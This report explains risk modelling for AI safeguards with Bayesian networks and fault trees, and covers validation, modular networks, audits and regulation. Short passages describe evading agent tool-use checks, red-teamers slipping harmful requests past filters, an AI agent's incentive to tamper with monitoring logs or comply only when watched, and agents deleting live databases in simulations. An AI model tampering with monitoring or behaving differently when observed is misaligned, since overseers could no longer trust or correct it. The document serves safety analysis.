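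| Defence | Harmful runs, original scenario | Harmful runs, adapted scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on tool use, such as allowlists and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

The comparison is not exact, because Wang and colleagues adapted only 25 of the 62 scenarios with defences, and the defences in those 25 may have been easier to get round. The difference between the defences is still informative. Many of the checks on tool use tested for a particular form of action, so changing the form was enough to get past them. One rule, for example, listed the web paths that the agent should not visit, and the variant put the same data at an unlisted path.

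Attackers can also respond to a safeguard by moving elsewhere. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examined whether activity fell or moved to other websites after the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the site MrDeepfakes went offline. It found that the activity was resilient to these events. Records from MrDeepfakes alone would have suggested that the activity had stopped.

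An analyst can model how attackers respond to a safeguard by adding a node for their methods, with an arrow from the safeguard, or by using time steps to represent a delayed response. But records from before a change in safeguards contain no direct information about how attackers will respond to it. Testing the safeguard against people who are trying to beat it can provide some. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), red-team members try to get harmful requests past an AI assistant's safeguards, and the developer plots each member's number of successful requests against the time spent. The resulting estimate includes adaptation, at least by people as skilled and patient as the testers.

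### Decision nodes and causal influence diagrams

In an influence diagram, monitoring becomes a decision node, so the diagram does not need a table of how often teams have used it in the past. The arrow from threat level to monitoring now shows only what the company knows when it chooses. If an incident costs 100 units and monitoring costs 2 units per deployment, the main policies compare as follows:

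| Policy | Incident rate | Expected cost per deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor nothing | 5.6% | 5.6 |
| Monitor everything | 2.8% | 4.8 |
| Monitor high-threat deployments only | 3.6% | 4.0 |

The company should monitor only the high-threat deployments, which is close to what it already does.

An analyst can compare a new policy with current practice by using what *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Causal Networks* (2013) calls a set decision, which is a choice between setting a variable to one of its states and doing nothing. Here, the company could require monitoring everywhere, forbid it, or do nothing and leave the choice to each team. The last option gives the present incident rate of 3.7%.

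*Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020) uses a similar node, a regime indicator, to show whether someone imposed a treatment or it arose naturally. In the monitoring example, this node has an arrow to monitoring but none to incidents. The missing arrow expresses the assumption that, at a given threat level, monitoring has the same effect whether a team chose it or head office imposed it. A reviewer can see this assumption in the diagram and question it. If attackers would change their methods in response to a company-wide rule, the analyst needs to add an arrow from the indicator to those methods.

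A decision node does not by itself make the numbers causal. *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (Heckerman, 2013) identifies two inadequacies in ordinary influence diagrams for representing cause, and introduces "causal influence diagrams" to correct one of them. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses the same name for influence diagrams whose arrows reflect the causal structure of the environment. Once the analyst specifies a policy for the decision node, such a diagram becomes an ordinary causal model, and the analyst can apply the do-operator to any variable, including those the decision-maker does not control.

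Everitt and colleagues use these diagrams mainly to predict what an AI system might do, so the system is the decision-maker. In one example, a recommender chooses posts to maximise clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by influencing the user's opinions. The effect through opinions may give the recommender an incentive to manipulate the user, which Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive. They also define a response incentive, which exists if every optimal policy depends on a given variable.

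Both ideas apply to monitoring. If an AI agent's reward depends on a monitoring log that the agent can alter, it may have an incentive to tamper with the log. If the agent can tell whether monitoring is on, it may have an incentive to follow the rules only then. Either incentive could make monitoring much less effective, even if no human attacker adapted to it. The graph shows only that such an incentive is possible, because whether it exists also depends on the probabilities and utilities. Even if it does exist, a trained system may not behave optimally and so may not act on it.

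This analysis covers a single decision, but a safeguard against attackers involves choices by both sides. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) distinguishes interventions made before the agents choose their policies from those made afterwards. If the company announces its monitoring before attackers choose their methods, the 4.0% figure applies. If it secretly adds monitoring afterwards, the 2.8% figure applies until attackers find out. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends this to agents who each see only some of the interventions. If attackers at half of the high-threat deployments knew about the monitoring, the incident rate would be 3.4%.

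### Removing a safeguard from a fault tree

A fault tree also relies on causal assumptions. To find what filter G contributes in the two-filter tree, the analyst sets G's miss probability to 1, and the risk of harm rises from 1% to 10%. This treats removing G as an intervention and assumes that F will still miss 10% of harmful requests without G.

A network user can overestimate the risk of switching G off by entering "G misses" as evidence. In the network with the common technique T, this gives a 32.5% risk of harm, because a miss makes it more likely that the request uses T. Switching G off provides no information about the request, so the correct calculation cuts the arrow from T to G. F's miss rate then stays at 10%, and the risk of harm is also 10%. The plain tree gives 10% either way, because its basic events have no parents.

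Trees can also mislead if their numbers come from confounded records. An event tree that branches only on monitoring would use the observed rates, 7.2% with monitoring and 2.5% without, and make monitoring look harmful. An analyst who branches on threat level first gets the correct rates, 2.8% with monitoring and 5.6% without. Pearl's 1995 paper credits Robins with a related event-tree model of interventions in 1986, so a network isn't essential for this calculation. But a network's arrows show which variables the analyst needs to adjust for.

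### Experiments on AI safeguards

If the company chose at random which deployments to monitor, threat level would no longer influence monitoring, so the arrow between them would be removed in practice and not just in the model. Threat levels would be similar in both groups on average, including unrecorded aspects of threat. Detecting the difference between incident rates of 2.8% and 5.6% with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, would take about 800 deployments per group. If incidents were 100 times rarer, it would take about 84,000 per group.

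Wang and colleagues avoid the wait for rare incidents by recreating them. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database, and the report blamed a test database that was also the live one. They built two offline copies of the situation that differed only in whether the tests used the live database or a temporary one. For each AI model, they estimated

P(harm | do(hazard)) − P(harm | do(no hazard))

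Current models deleted the live records in about half of the runs with the shared database and in none of the 15 runs without it. A separate test database is a safeguard, so the difference estimates what that safeguard would prevent. Across 108 reconstructions of various incidents, the five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and at most 1% without it.

They tested warnings in a similar way, using scenarios in which each model usually caused harm. When a note after each tool output named the hazard and its consequence, the rate of harmful runs fell to 1 in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but was as high as 62% for the other models. With a note of the same length that did not mention the hazard, the rate stayed between 83% and 98%. A network that gave warnings the same effect on every AI model would therefore be wrong. The experiment used simulations and required someone to know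 the hazard in advance, so its percentages are not forecasts for live systems.

Live experiments are harder to arrange. Kireyev (2026) points out in *RAW* that to measure the effect of refusing dangerous requests, a developer would have to answer some that it would normally refuse. Kireyev instead used the randomness in chatbot responses, since the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. In 7 of the 13 datasets that allowed a precise estimate, refusals made users less likely to continue the conversation, by between 3 and 17 percentage points. This could help estimate the safeguard's drawbacks in an influence diagram, but it does not show how much harm the refusals prevented, because a user who leaves may have given up or switched to another chatbot. The estimates could also be confounded if an unrecorded feature of a prompt affects both whether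 the model refuses and whether the user continues.

Other field studies are similarly limited. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested warnings inside chatbot conversations with 45 users and examined their risk awareness and chatbot use, but not incidents. In the randomised trial in *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), chatbots talked to people who had posted toxic comments, and none of the six outcomes differed significantly from the control group's. The chatbot was the safeguard in that trial, but the result illustrates why plausible safeguards need testing.

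A staged rollout may be easier to accept than a lottery, because everyone eventually gets the safeguard. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) studied a writing tool that Change.org released in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before Australia. The study compared the change in the early countries with the change in Australia over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. A developer could introduce a safeguard in the same way. If incidents fell from 5% to 3.5% in the early region and from 4% to 3.6% in the late one, the estimated effect would be a fall of 1.1 percentage points. The study also estimated the effect week by week. If a safeguard's effect shrank over time, that could be a sign of adaptation.

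*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model may change during a study and that effects can spread from one group to another. It recommends fixing the model version and choosing groups that do not influence each other. Such groups are hard to find when attackers can move between them. Suppose two regions each have 100 incidents a month, and monitoring in the first drives 30 of them into the second. The first region now has 70 incidents and the second has 130, so a difference-in-differences estimate would be that monitoring prevented 60 incidents a month, when it prevented none. The company could catch this error by also tracking the total for both regions, which is still 200.

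## Whether large networks can be built from modules and kept up to date

A single network covering all of a developer's safeguards, deployments and likely attackers could need hundreds of nodes, and analysts would have to revise it whenever an AI model or a filter changed. Programmers manage large programs by writing a part once and reusing it, and researchers have applied the same idea to Bayesian networks since the 1990s. Modules make large networks easier to draw and edit, but an analyst can still forget a shared cause, and modules can make the omission harder to notice.

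### Classes and instances

Koller and Pfeffer (1997), in *Object-Oriented Bayesian Networks*, compare building a large network by hand to programming with logic circuits. To reuse part of a network, the analyst has to copy it, then repeat any later correction in every copy. In an object-oriented network, the analyst instead describes a type of thing once, as a class, and places as many instances of it as needed. A class has three types of node:

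- Input nodes stand for outside variables that affect the module.
- Output nodes can be parents of variables elsewhere in the network.
- Hidden nodes have no direct connection to anything outside.

MTAIR's modules mainly divide a big diagram into readable pieces, whereas a class can also be reused with its probabilities.

The two filters can share one "safeguard" class. Its input is whether the request uses technique T, its hidden node is the filter's condition (working, degraded or off), and its output is whether the filter misses. With the earlier figures, a filter misses 55% of requests with T and 5% of the rest, averaged over its condition. F and G are two instances of the class connected to the same node for T, and the risk of harm is 3.25%, as before. The class takes eight numbers and T takes one, so a network with ten such filters would need nine numbers, compared with 81 without a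 shared class.

How the filters are connected matters as much as the class that defines them. If the analyst gave each filter its own node for T, both with a frequency of 10%, every table would still be correct and each filter would still miss 10% of harmful requests. But the calculated risk of harm would fall to 1%, because the two nodes for T would be independent.

Koller and Pfeffer prove that every object-oriented network corresponds to an ordinary Bayesian network, so modules change how people write the model but not what it can represent. Their framework also allows subclasses, which inherit most of a class and change the rest. In their example, a sports car inherits the general model of a car but has a different engine.

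### What a module can hide

Once we know the variables that cross a module's boundary, its hidden nodes tell us nothing more about the rest of the network. Koller and Pfeffer use this property to speed up calculation, but it is an assumption about the world that may be false. Suppose F and G run on the same servers, so they are always in the same condition:

| Condition of both filters | Share of harmful requests | Both miss |
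|---|---|---|
| Working | 90% | 2.7% |
| Degraded | 8% | 8.0% |
| Off | 2% | 100% |
| All requests | 100% | 5.1% |

The modular network would still give 3.25%, because each filter's condition is hidden inside its own module. A fault tree makes the same error if it has separate basic events for the two outages. The analyst can correct the network by moving the condition out of the class and making it a second input, but only once they know about the servers. If different teams maintain the two modules, there may be nobody responsible for what the modules share, even if each module is accurate.

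### Joining accident networks for offshore drilling

Khakzad Rostami's thesis includes a version of a 2013 paper with Khan and Amyotte that uses modules to model blowouts in deepwater drilling. A blowout begins with a kick, an unwanted flow of gas, oil or water into the well. The kick leads to a blowout if the crew doesn't notice it, or if the safety valves or the well's steel casing fail.

He started with a bow-tie that combined a fault tree for the kick (10 basic events), a fault tree for failure to detect it (14 basic events), and an event tree for the barriers. He turned each tree into a module and put the four valves in a smaller module inside the barrier module. The bow-tie gave a blowout probability of 2.55 in a million. Adding a module for common causes raised this to 4.60 in a million.

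This module contains two common causes. One is a density meter that the crew uses both to mix the drilling mud and to check returning mud for signs of a kick. The other is poor cementing, which can make the casing fail and is assumed to raise the probability of losing drilling mud from 1% to 10%. Losing mud can start a kick.

Nearly all of the increase comes from the cement. The published figures fit a model in which cementing is poor with probability 0.0002 and always makes the casing fail. Poor cementing then raises the probability of a kick from 1.2% to about 2.2%, and the two together contribute

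0.0002 × 0.0225 = 4.5 in a million

Unnoticed kicks add only about 0.1 in a million. The shared meter hardly matters, because the crew can also notice a kick from tank levels, flow, pressure and several other signs.

An analyst could get almost the same answer from the bow-tie by calculating it once for good cementing and once for poor. The modular version is more convenient because it keeps the three original diagrams recognisable and can include more common causes without a separate calculation for each combination. But the original trees had treated mud loss and casing failure as unrelated, and dividing the network the same way would have preserved that mistake. Khakzad Rostami had to look for causes that affected more than one module and add connections for them.

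### Fragments and recurring patterns

Koller and Pfeffer's networks have a fixed structure, so they can't represent uncertainty about the number of objects. They are also poorly suited to objects that influence one another over time. Both limits matter for AI, where the number of attackers or AI agents may be unknown.

*Network Fragments* (Laskey and Mahoney, 1997) offers a more flexible approach for military intelligence, where the number of enemy units varies and only some have radar. Analysts store small pieces of network, called fragments, and assemble them into a new network for each situation. Each fragment contains the probabilities for its "resident" variables and takes its "input" variables from elsewhere. An analyst assessing the risks of a chatbot that can't use tools would leave out the fragments about tool misuse.

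Two fragments can also describe different causes of the same variable, and a rule such as noisy-OR then combines them. If the causes interact, as two attack techniques might, combining the fragments could introduce an error even if each fragment is correct.

*Building large-scale Bayesian networks* (Neil, Fenton and Nielson, 2000) objects that whoever writes a fragment has to know which other fragments share its variables, which makes the fragments less separate. *SPOOK* (1999), which describes a successor to object-oriented networks, compares fragments to macros, pieces of code that a computer pastes into a program before running it. Fragments are flexible, but the finished network does not keep the modular structure.

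Neil and colleagues wanted to help people decide what to put in a module. After analysing dozens of networks, they identified five recurring patterns, which they call idioms:

- **Definition:** several variables combine into one, as frequency and severity combine into risk.
- **Cause and consequence:** the inputs to a process predict its outputs.
- **Measurement:** an observed value depends on the true value and the accuracy of the measurement.
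- **Induction:** past cases inform an estimate for a new case, adjusted for how similar they are.
- **Reconciliation:** two models estimate the same quantity, and the network combines their evidence.

The measurement pattern is especially useful for AI evaluations, because a clean result can come from either a safe model or a bad test. Suppose 20% of models have a dangerous fault, and good testing finds the fault 90% of the time while poor testing finds it 30% of the time. After a clean result, the probability of a fault is 2.4% if the testing was good and 15% if it was poor. A network that treated the test result as the model's true condition would put that probability at zero in both cases.

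The definition pattern can also shrink large tables. If A has three parents, B, C and D, and each variable has four states, A's table has 256 entries. Combining C and D into a new four-state variable replaces that table with two of 64 entries each, for a total of 128, not the 64 that Neil and colleagues give. This works only if C and D affect A solely through the new variable. For example, if incompetent testers and a complicated product make a test fail in different ways, a single "test quality" variable would lose that difference.

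They used these methods to build a 350-node network for vehicle reliability, and reported that relative novices could use the methods to construct realistic graphs. Neil and Fenton (2005), in *Improved Methods for building large-scale Bayesian Networks*, list further applications, including the risk of mid-air collisions over Britain. These projects show that large modular networks are feasible, but not that they predict better than smaller ones.

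### How the cost of calculation grows

The number of nodes is a poor guide to how hard a network is to calculate. Software usually groups the variables into overlapping clusters, arranges the clusters in a tree and passes results between neighbours. The treewidth is the size of the largest cluster minus one, using the arrangement that keeps that cluster as small as possible. Every variable has to share some cluster with all its parents. With n variables, s states per variable and a treewidth of w, the tables have at most about

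n × s^(w + 1)

entries. A thousand two-state variables with a treewidth of 5 need about 64,000 entries, which is trivial for a computer. With a treewidth of 30, one cluster alone could need two billion.

Modules help if few variables cross their boundaries. Koller and Pfeffer show that computation then grows in proportion to the number of modules, but still exponentially with the size of the largest cluster of variables inside any module. A common cause that affects every module adds at most one to the treewidth, because the software can include it in every cluster. Ten two-state common causes could therefore multiply the computation by up to 1,024.

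If the treewidth stays below a fixed limit, exact calculation takes time proportional to the network's size. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2010), argued that small treewidth is also necessary for any efficient method that works for arbitrary probability tables. Their proof assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a standard logic problem, 3-SAT, takes exponential time to solve. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a computer-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The 2010 argument therefore no longer shows that small treewidth is necessary, and Kwisthout's 2015 extension of it to finding the most probable explanation of the evidence no longer holds up either.

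Large networks remain difficult even so, because exact inference is still NP-hard, a result that never relied on the hypothesis. Kwisthout and Bodlaender (2009), in *Conditional Lower Bounds on the Complexity of Probabilistic Inference*, note that even the yes-or-no version of inference is complete for PP, a class of problems at least as hard as NP. The refutation doesn't directly provide a faster method for Bayesian networks, because a faster 3-SAT method only determines whether a logical formula has any solution, while inference has to add up the probabilities of all the scenarios that fit the evidence. Separately, Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout (2022), in *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference*, use a different conjecture to suggest that exact methods need memory that grows exponentially with treewidth.

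For now, analysts should keep treewidth low where they can and use approximate methods where they can't. The simplest approximation is to simulate the network many times and count the outcomes, but this is slow for rare events. At 4.6 blowouts per million runs, it would take about 22 million runs to see 100.

### Who maintains a shared module

A correction or mistake made in a shared class or fragment reaches every network that uses it. Suppose new tests show that a working filter misses 70% of requests with T, up from 52%. If an analyst changes the shared class, the risk of harm rises from 3.25% to 5.3%. But if the tests covered only F, and G doesn't have the same weakness, the analyst should create a subclass for F, which gives a risk of 4.1%. The owner of the class therefore needs to know which filters a test result applies to, but may not work for the team that runs them.

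Records of a network's past versions would let others see why an estimate changed. *Knowledge Engineering for Large Belief Networks* describes Netview, a tool with version control that its developers used on a network derived from a large medical knowledge base. A published AI risk estimate should at least identify the version of every module behind it. Otherwise, readers could not tell whether a lower estimate came from a better safeguard or an edited probability table.

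Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe also wanted records of the assumptions. These would list each parameter with its evidence and a level of confidence, so that maintainers could see which parameters new information had probably invalidated. Threat intelligence, incident databases and logs of how attackers use AI models could prompt a review. Whether they do depends on who has access to the information and who has the authority and resources to act on it.

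The workshop paper suggests that separate groups could share parts of their models, such as common attack steps or recurring risk factors, to avoid duplicated work and make results easier to compare. They would first have to agree on definitions and how to maintain the shared parts. The MITRE ATT&CK catalogue is a good starting point for cyber attacks, but the paper reports no known equivalent for chemical or biological weapons, harmful manipulation or loss of control. Some participants thought AI developers should produce at least the baseline risk models. Developers would then be the natural first owners of modules about their own safeguards, but they would be less suitable owners of a module about attackers because each developer sees only the attacks on its own systems.

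### Several models instead of one

Participants broadly agreed that the field will probably need several risk models. The workshop paper suggests running models with different structures side by side, as climate scientists and epidemiologists do. Bayesian model averaging can combine their forecasts, weighting each by how well its model has predicted events so far.

The filter example now has three candidate models, which give a risk of harm of 1% if the filters are independent, 3.25% if they share only T, and 5.1% if they also share servers. Suppose the developer gives the three models equal weight, then sends 1,000 harmful requests through both filters and finds that 50 get past both. The model with shared servers would then have about 98% of the weight, and the independent model almost none. The requests would have to be spread over a long period, because otherwise a single outage could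 account for most of the misses. No such test exists for a catastrophe that has never happened, so the weights for models of one would depend mostly on judgement.

Models can also give different estimates of a risk and still lead to the same decision. If a harm costs 100 units, the second filter saves 9 units per harmful request in the independent model, 6.75 in the model with T and 4.9 in the model with shared servers. At a price of 4 units, the filter is worth running in all three models, so the developer doesn't need to know which is right. At 6 units, it isn't worth running if the filters share servers, so the developer should check whether they do before buying.

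According to the workshop paper, agreement between models built on different assumptions is a reason for more confidence. Agreement is weaker evidence when the models share modules. If three groups use the same module to represent attackers, an error in it will push all their estimates in the same direction, and averaging won't remove it. Groups that want to compare results could share definitions and attack steps but estimate the most influential probabilities separately.

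## Whether auditors and regulators can check a network

An auditor of a risk model has to check its structure, numbers and arithmetic, and then look for anything important the analyst left out. An auditor can do all of this for a Bayesian network, but it takes longer than for a plain fault tree because a network contains more claims. Fault trees are also better established in technical standards and regulatory practice. The AI rules adopted so far in the European Union and the United States largely leave the choice of method to developers.

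### The same system as a tree and as a network

Suppose an auditor receives the original fault tree for the two-filter system and a network for the same system that includes technique T and the three possible conditions of each filter.

| | Fault tree | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Would the events below each gate really cause the one above? | Does each arrow reflect a real dependence, and is each missing arrow justified? |
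| Numbers | 2 miss rates | 17 probabilities, most of them for particular combinations of conditions |
| Arithmetic | One multiplication | A calculation that is easiest to repeat in separate software |
| Omissions | Missing causes, including shared ones | Missing variables, states and arrows |

Most of the extra work comes from what the model covers, not from the type of diagram. A fault tree recalculated for every combination of T and the filters' conditions would need the same 17 numbers.

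Each diagram shows only some of the model's assumptions. The fault tree shows that harm requires both filters to miss, but not that the 1% risk depends on the misses being independent. In the network, the arrows from T to both filters show the shared cause, but only the tables show how strong its effect is. If the tables gave each filter a 10% miss rate both with and without T, the risk would fall back to 1% and the graph would look the same. An auditor who looked only at the graph would think the model had accounted for the shared cause.

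An auditor can also test a missing arrow. Nothing in this network connects the conditions of the two filters, which implies that their outages are unrelated. The auditor could send 1,000 harmful requests without T through both filters over several months. If the network is right, two or three should get past both. If the filters share servers and are always in the same condition, about 22 should.

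### What standards list and what regulators use

An auditor can compare a developer's fault tree with an agreed way of drawing one. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets technical standards for electrical and electronic equipment, has a separate standard for fault trees, IEC 61025. According to IEC's *risk assessment standards* page, the standard defines the symbols and terms and describes how to construct and analyse a tree. The current edition dates from 2006, and a new one is in progress. The existence of a standard does not by itself show that any regulator relies on the method.

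IEC's *Risk management* (2019), a broader guide numbered IEC 31010, includes both fault trees and Bayesian networks. Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2021) reproduces the text. The guide refers readers to IEC 61025 for more detail on fault trees. For Bayesian networks, it lists two textbooks, a technical report on native fish in Australia and a software tutorial.

IEC 31010 describes networks as transparent and easy to understand, but says that building them takes expertise and that someone can enter a wrong number and still get a believable answer. It calls fault trees disciplined and highly systematic, but warns that analysts may overlook shared components or operators and so underestimate the risk. It doesn't rank the two methods. BSI, the British standards body, notes that the guide makes no recommendation about how well any technique works in a given situation. An auditor would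 therefore learn very little from a developer's statement that its network "follows IEC 31010".

The same guide describes a stricter method, layers of protection analysis, which counts a safeguard only if it is independent of the others and auditable. Standard procedures and inspections generally don't count. Under this rule, a developer could not count F and G as two layers, because T weakens both. The rule is easy to apply, but it gives no credit for the partial protection that a second filter provides.

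The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has encouraged probabilistic risk assessment since 1995, as far as methods and data allow. Existing assessments of nuclear plants use event trees and fault trees. However, the NRC's *Developing a Bayesian Belief Network Model* (2018) explains that licensing of digital control systems relies on deterministic criteria, which are fixed engineering requirements rather than probabilities.

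Researchers, mostly from outside laboratories, wrote that report to estimate how often reactor protection software would fail when needed. The report's network covers five phases of development, from requirements to installation. In each phase, the quality of the work affects how many defects programmers introduce, and the quality of the checking affects how many of them reviewers find. If programmers introduced 50 defects in a phase and reviewers found 90% of them, 5 would pass to the next phase. Experts helped choose the variables in one round and supplied probabilities in another. In a third, people familiar with two real systems, one at a test reactor in Idaho and the other a Korean prototype, assessed how well each system's developers had carried out each task.

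An auditor could check much of this model. The quality scores refer to specific tasks, such as tracing each part of the design to a requirement, and the report includes the detailed graph, a list of the experts and the distributions fitted to their answers. The researchers also recalculated results without the two most divergent opinions. But they assumed, for simplicity, that the probability of failure is proportional to the number of remaining defects. The model therefore gives a defect in a rarely used display the same weight as one in the command that shuts down the reactor. A reviewer could easily miss this assumption among the many expert estimates.

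The report concludes that its results are inappropriate for regulatory decisions because the researchers had limited data and incomplete knowledge of both systems. It was meant to test whether the method was feasible. If the NRC accepted such an estimate, analysts would still have to enter it as an event in the existing trees.

In *Examination of Bayesian Belief Network for Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems* (1998), Littlewood, Strigini and colleagues found that one variable needed a large probability table, which raised difficult questions about how to handle such tables. Littlewood and Strigini later helped formulate the approach in the 2018 report. Idaho National Laboratory now has a tool, BAHAMAS, that uses a network instead of test data to trace software failures to human errors.

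Some safety programmes do not rely on probabilities from either kind of diagram. Touzet and colleagues describe SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for certifying that its submarines can stay watertight and recover from flooding. Engineers use fault trees and event trees to work out what could go wrong, but certification requires facts that someone can verify by observation, measurement or testing, so the programme excludes probabilistic assessments. Similarly, an aircraft manufacturer must show that a plane can still climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is.

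Touzet and colleagues argue that the most severe AI risks call for guarantees of this kind, but that developers don't yet understand the internal logic of their models well enough to give them. Developers could still give such guarantees for some of the safeguards around a model. If filters F and G share servers, the risk of harm is 5.1%, including 2 percentage points from times when both filters are off. Requiring the system to block every request at those times would reduce the risk to 3.1%, and an inspector could test compliance by switching the filters off.

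### Seven tests for networks built from opinion

In *A proposed validation framework for expert elicited Bayesian Networks*, Pitchforth and Mengersen (2013) asked how to check a network when there are no outcomes to compare it with. They were building one to model how long arriving passengers take to get through Australian airports. They borrowed seven tests from psychometrics, the measurement of things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence. The table applies the tests to the filter network.

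| Type of validity | Question for the filter network |
|---|---|
| Nomological | Does it fit with existing research on how attackers get round filters? |
| Face | Does it look right to experts? |
| Content | Does it contain all the relevant variables and states, and no irrelevant ones? |
| Concurrent | Where it shares a part with a related network, do the two versions match? |
| Convergent | Does it resemble models of similar systems, such as spam filters? |
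| Discriminant | Does it differ from models of systems that work differently, such as water filters? |
| Predictive | Does it behave as the real filters do, including in extreme cases? |

Pitchforth and Mengersen consider face validity the weakest test, though it is among the most common. Experts who helped to build a network rarely disagree with their own judgements, so a separate group should review it. Pitchforth and Mengersen also suggest showing experts several versions of a network, only one of which is genuine, and asking them to pick it out. Some content checks are simpler, such as noticing that a node whose only states are "more than 12 people" and "fewer than 12 people" has no state for exactly 12.

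Most of these tests compare the network with other models or with what people already believe. If the whole field had overlooked T, a network without T could pass all of them except perhaps the predictive test. When no data exist, Pitchforth and Mengersen allow the predictive test to use a hypothetical model, which could also leave out T. They accept that the tests can only add to the weight of evidence and often can't settle whether a network is valid.

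In their January paper, Jackson and colleagues adapt five of the tests to networks for AI-enabled cyber attacks, leaving out convergent and discriminant validity. For predictive validity, they suggest giving a network data from before a known attack and checking whether it predicts the attack. One possible test case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work for a Chinese state-sponsored group. Auditors would need to include periods without such attacks, because otherwise a network that always predicted an attack would get a perfect score.

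Participants in the 2026 workshop proposed testing parts of a risk model when nobody can test the whole. According to Jackson and colleagues, one source of evidence could be uplift studies, which measure how much better novices perform a task with access to an AI model. An auditor should compare the results of these studies with the network's estimates before the analyst adds the results to the network's probability tables, because the two would be expected to agree afterwards.

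### Finding mistakes by changing inputs and rebuilding

The IEC guide suggests checking extreme cases to find data-entry errors. Suppose an analyst enters F's miss rate for requests with T as 5.5% instead of 55%. The overall risk of harm falls from 3.25% to about 0.5%, which looks plausible for a system with two filters. But if the auditor sets T to "present", the network gives a risk of only 3%. Anyone who knows that each filter misses more than half of such requests would expect closer to 30%.

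A sensitivity analysis changes the inputs one at a time to see which matter most. If T becomes a tenth more common, the risk rises from 3.25% to 3.55%. If F's miss rate for requests without T rises by a tenth, the risk rises to 3.27%. The auditor should therefore spend more time on the evidence about T. But this method covers only the variables in the model, so changing the inputs of the original two-filter tree would not reveal that T was missing.

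Workshop participants also suggested checking whether the ranking of the most important inputs stays the same when different experts supply the numbers. A stable ranking would mean the results depend less on the choice of experts. It would not show that the network's structure was right, since all the experts would be filling in the same graph.

If an analyst publishes every table, outsiders can recalculate the results and find mistakes such as AMTAIR's swapped figures and the misplaced zero behind Rushdi and Al-Qwasmi's estimate for a failed processor. That estimate came from a fault-tree formula, so publishing the inputs matters for fault trees as well.

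Recalculating a model from its own tables will reproduce any omission. A stronger check is to give a second team only a description of the system and ask it to build its own model. If the second model includes node T and the first does not, comparing the graphs will show why their estimates differ. Building a second model takes much more work than recalculation, so it makes most sense for models that will inform major decisions.

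Reviewers also need to know the reasons behind a model. Perkins, Tai and Marsh, in *A framework to present Bayesian networks to domain experts and potential users*, note that the assumptions behind most networks are often clear only to the people who developed them. They propose recording the evidence for and against a network and the relevant factors its developers chose to exclude. A record of exclusions would be especially useful to an auditor, because neither a fault tree nor a network shows what the analyst considered and rejected.

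Some evidence suggests that networks help people without specialist training to reason. The BARD project developed software that guides beginners through building a network. In a laboratory experiment, laypeople who used it solved complex probability problems better than people who had only general training in probabilistic reasoning. But the participants built their own models, whereas an auditor has to find mistakes in someone else's. The experiment also did not compare networks with fault trees.

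### What AI rules require

Under the EU's code of practice, developers are expected to do both risk modelling and risk estimation. The code doesn't define "state of the art", so a developer could submit a fault tree, a network or something else.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, also leaves the method open. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, the law requires developers of frontier models to define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, which covers events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also publish their risk assessments and their plans for reducing the risks. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to disclose how they address severe harms and to report critical safety incidents.

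Under these rules, an auditor can check, for example, whether a developer has published an assessment, but has much less basis for rejecting a poor one. If one developer used the plain tree for the filters and reported a 1% risk, and another included T and reported 3.25%, both could say they had modelled the risk. The California figures also set a minimum size of harm but no maximum probability, so even with a perfect network, a regulator could not determine whether the risk was acceptable.

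### Who builds the model and who sees it

Touzet and colleagues outline one way regulators could use such models. Developers would have to model specific scenarios and account for dependencies between events. Independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance when deciding whether to allow deployment. They leave open who should choose the auditors, whether the results should be public, and whether AI needs an international body like those for aviation and nuclear energy.

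Some workshop participants thought that outside evaluators should be free to challenge or extend developers' models using their own information. Participants also discussed rules to protect auditors' independence, such as barring an organisation that has provided services to a developer from later auditing it. The workshop paper suggests assigning evaluators at random. This would make it harder for a developer to choose a lenient auditor, but it requires a pool of qualified people, and the paper reports that few experts understand both AI and the relevant type of harm.

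Publishing a complete model could also help attackers by showing which step of an attack is easiest or which safeguard is weakest. Participants therefore favoured tiered disclosure, in which the public would see the main findings and trusted technical bodies would see the details. They thought a model's structure might often be more useful to share than its raw numbers, which may be more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere.

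Outsiders who see only the structure can look for missing causes but can't check the calculated risk. In the earlier example, the same graph of two filters gave a risk anywhere from 0.8% to 10.3%, depending on which inputs the developer chose from the ranges it could defend. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the graph and let an auditor see the probability tables. The auditor could then report publicly whether the calculation is correct and how much the result changes under other plausible inputs.

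Developers may also hesitate to disclose a risk before they have a way to reduce it, for fear of lawsuits or damage to their reputation. Participants suggested legal protection for organisations that report such risks in good faith. They also wanted a body outside both government and industry to collect the information. They pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which was set up because companies hesitated to share data directly with regulators.

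Participants warned that many current models may give only a lower bound on the total risk, because they cover a limited set of scenarios. This is a serious problem if a regulator compares the result with a fixed limit. Suppose the limit is 5% and an audited network gives a 3.25% risk from requests that get past both filters. The developer is within the limit only if all other routes to harm, such as theft of the model, add less than 1.75 percentage points. The auditor should therefore list the routes the network leaves out, and the regulator should either ask for an estimate of each or set a stricter limit for the routes the network covers.
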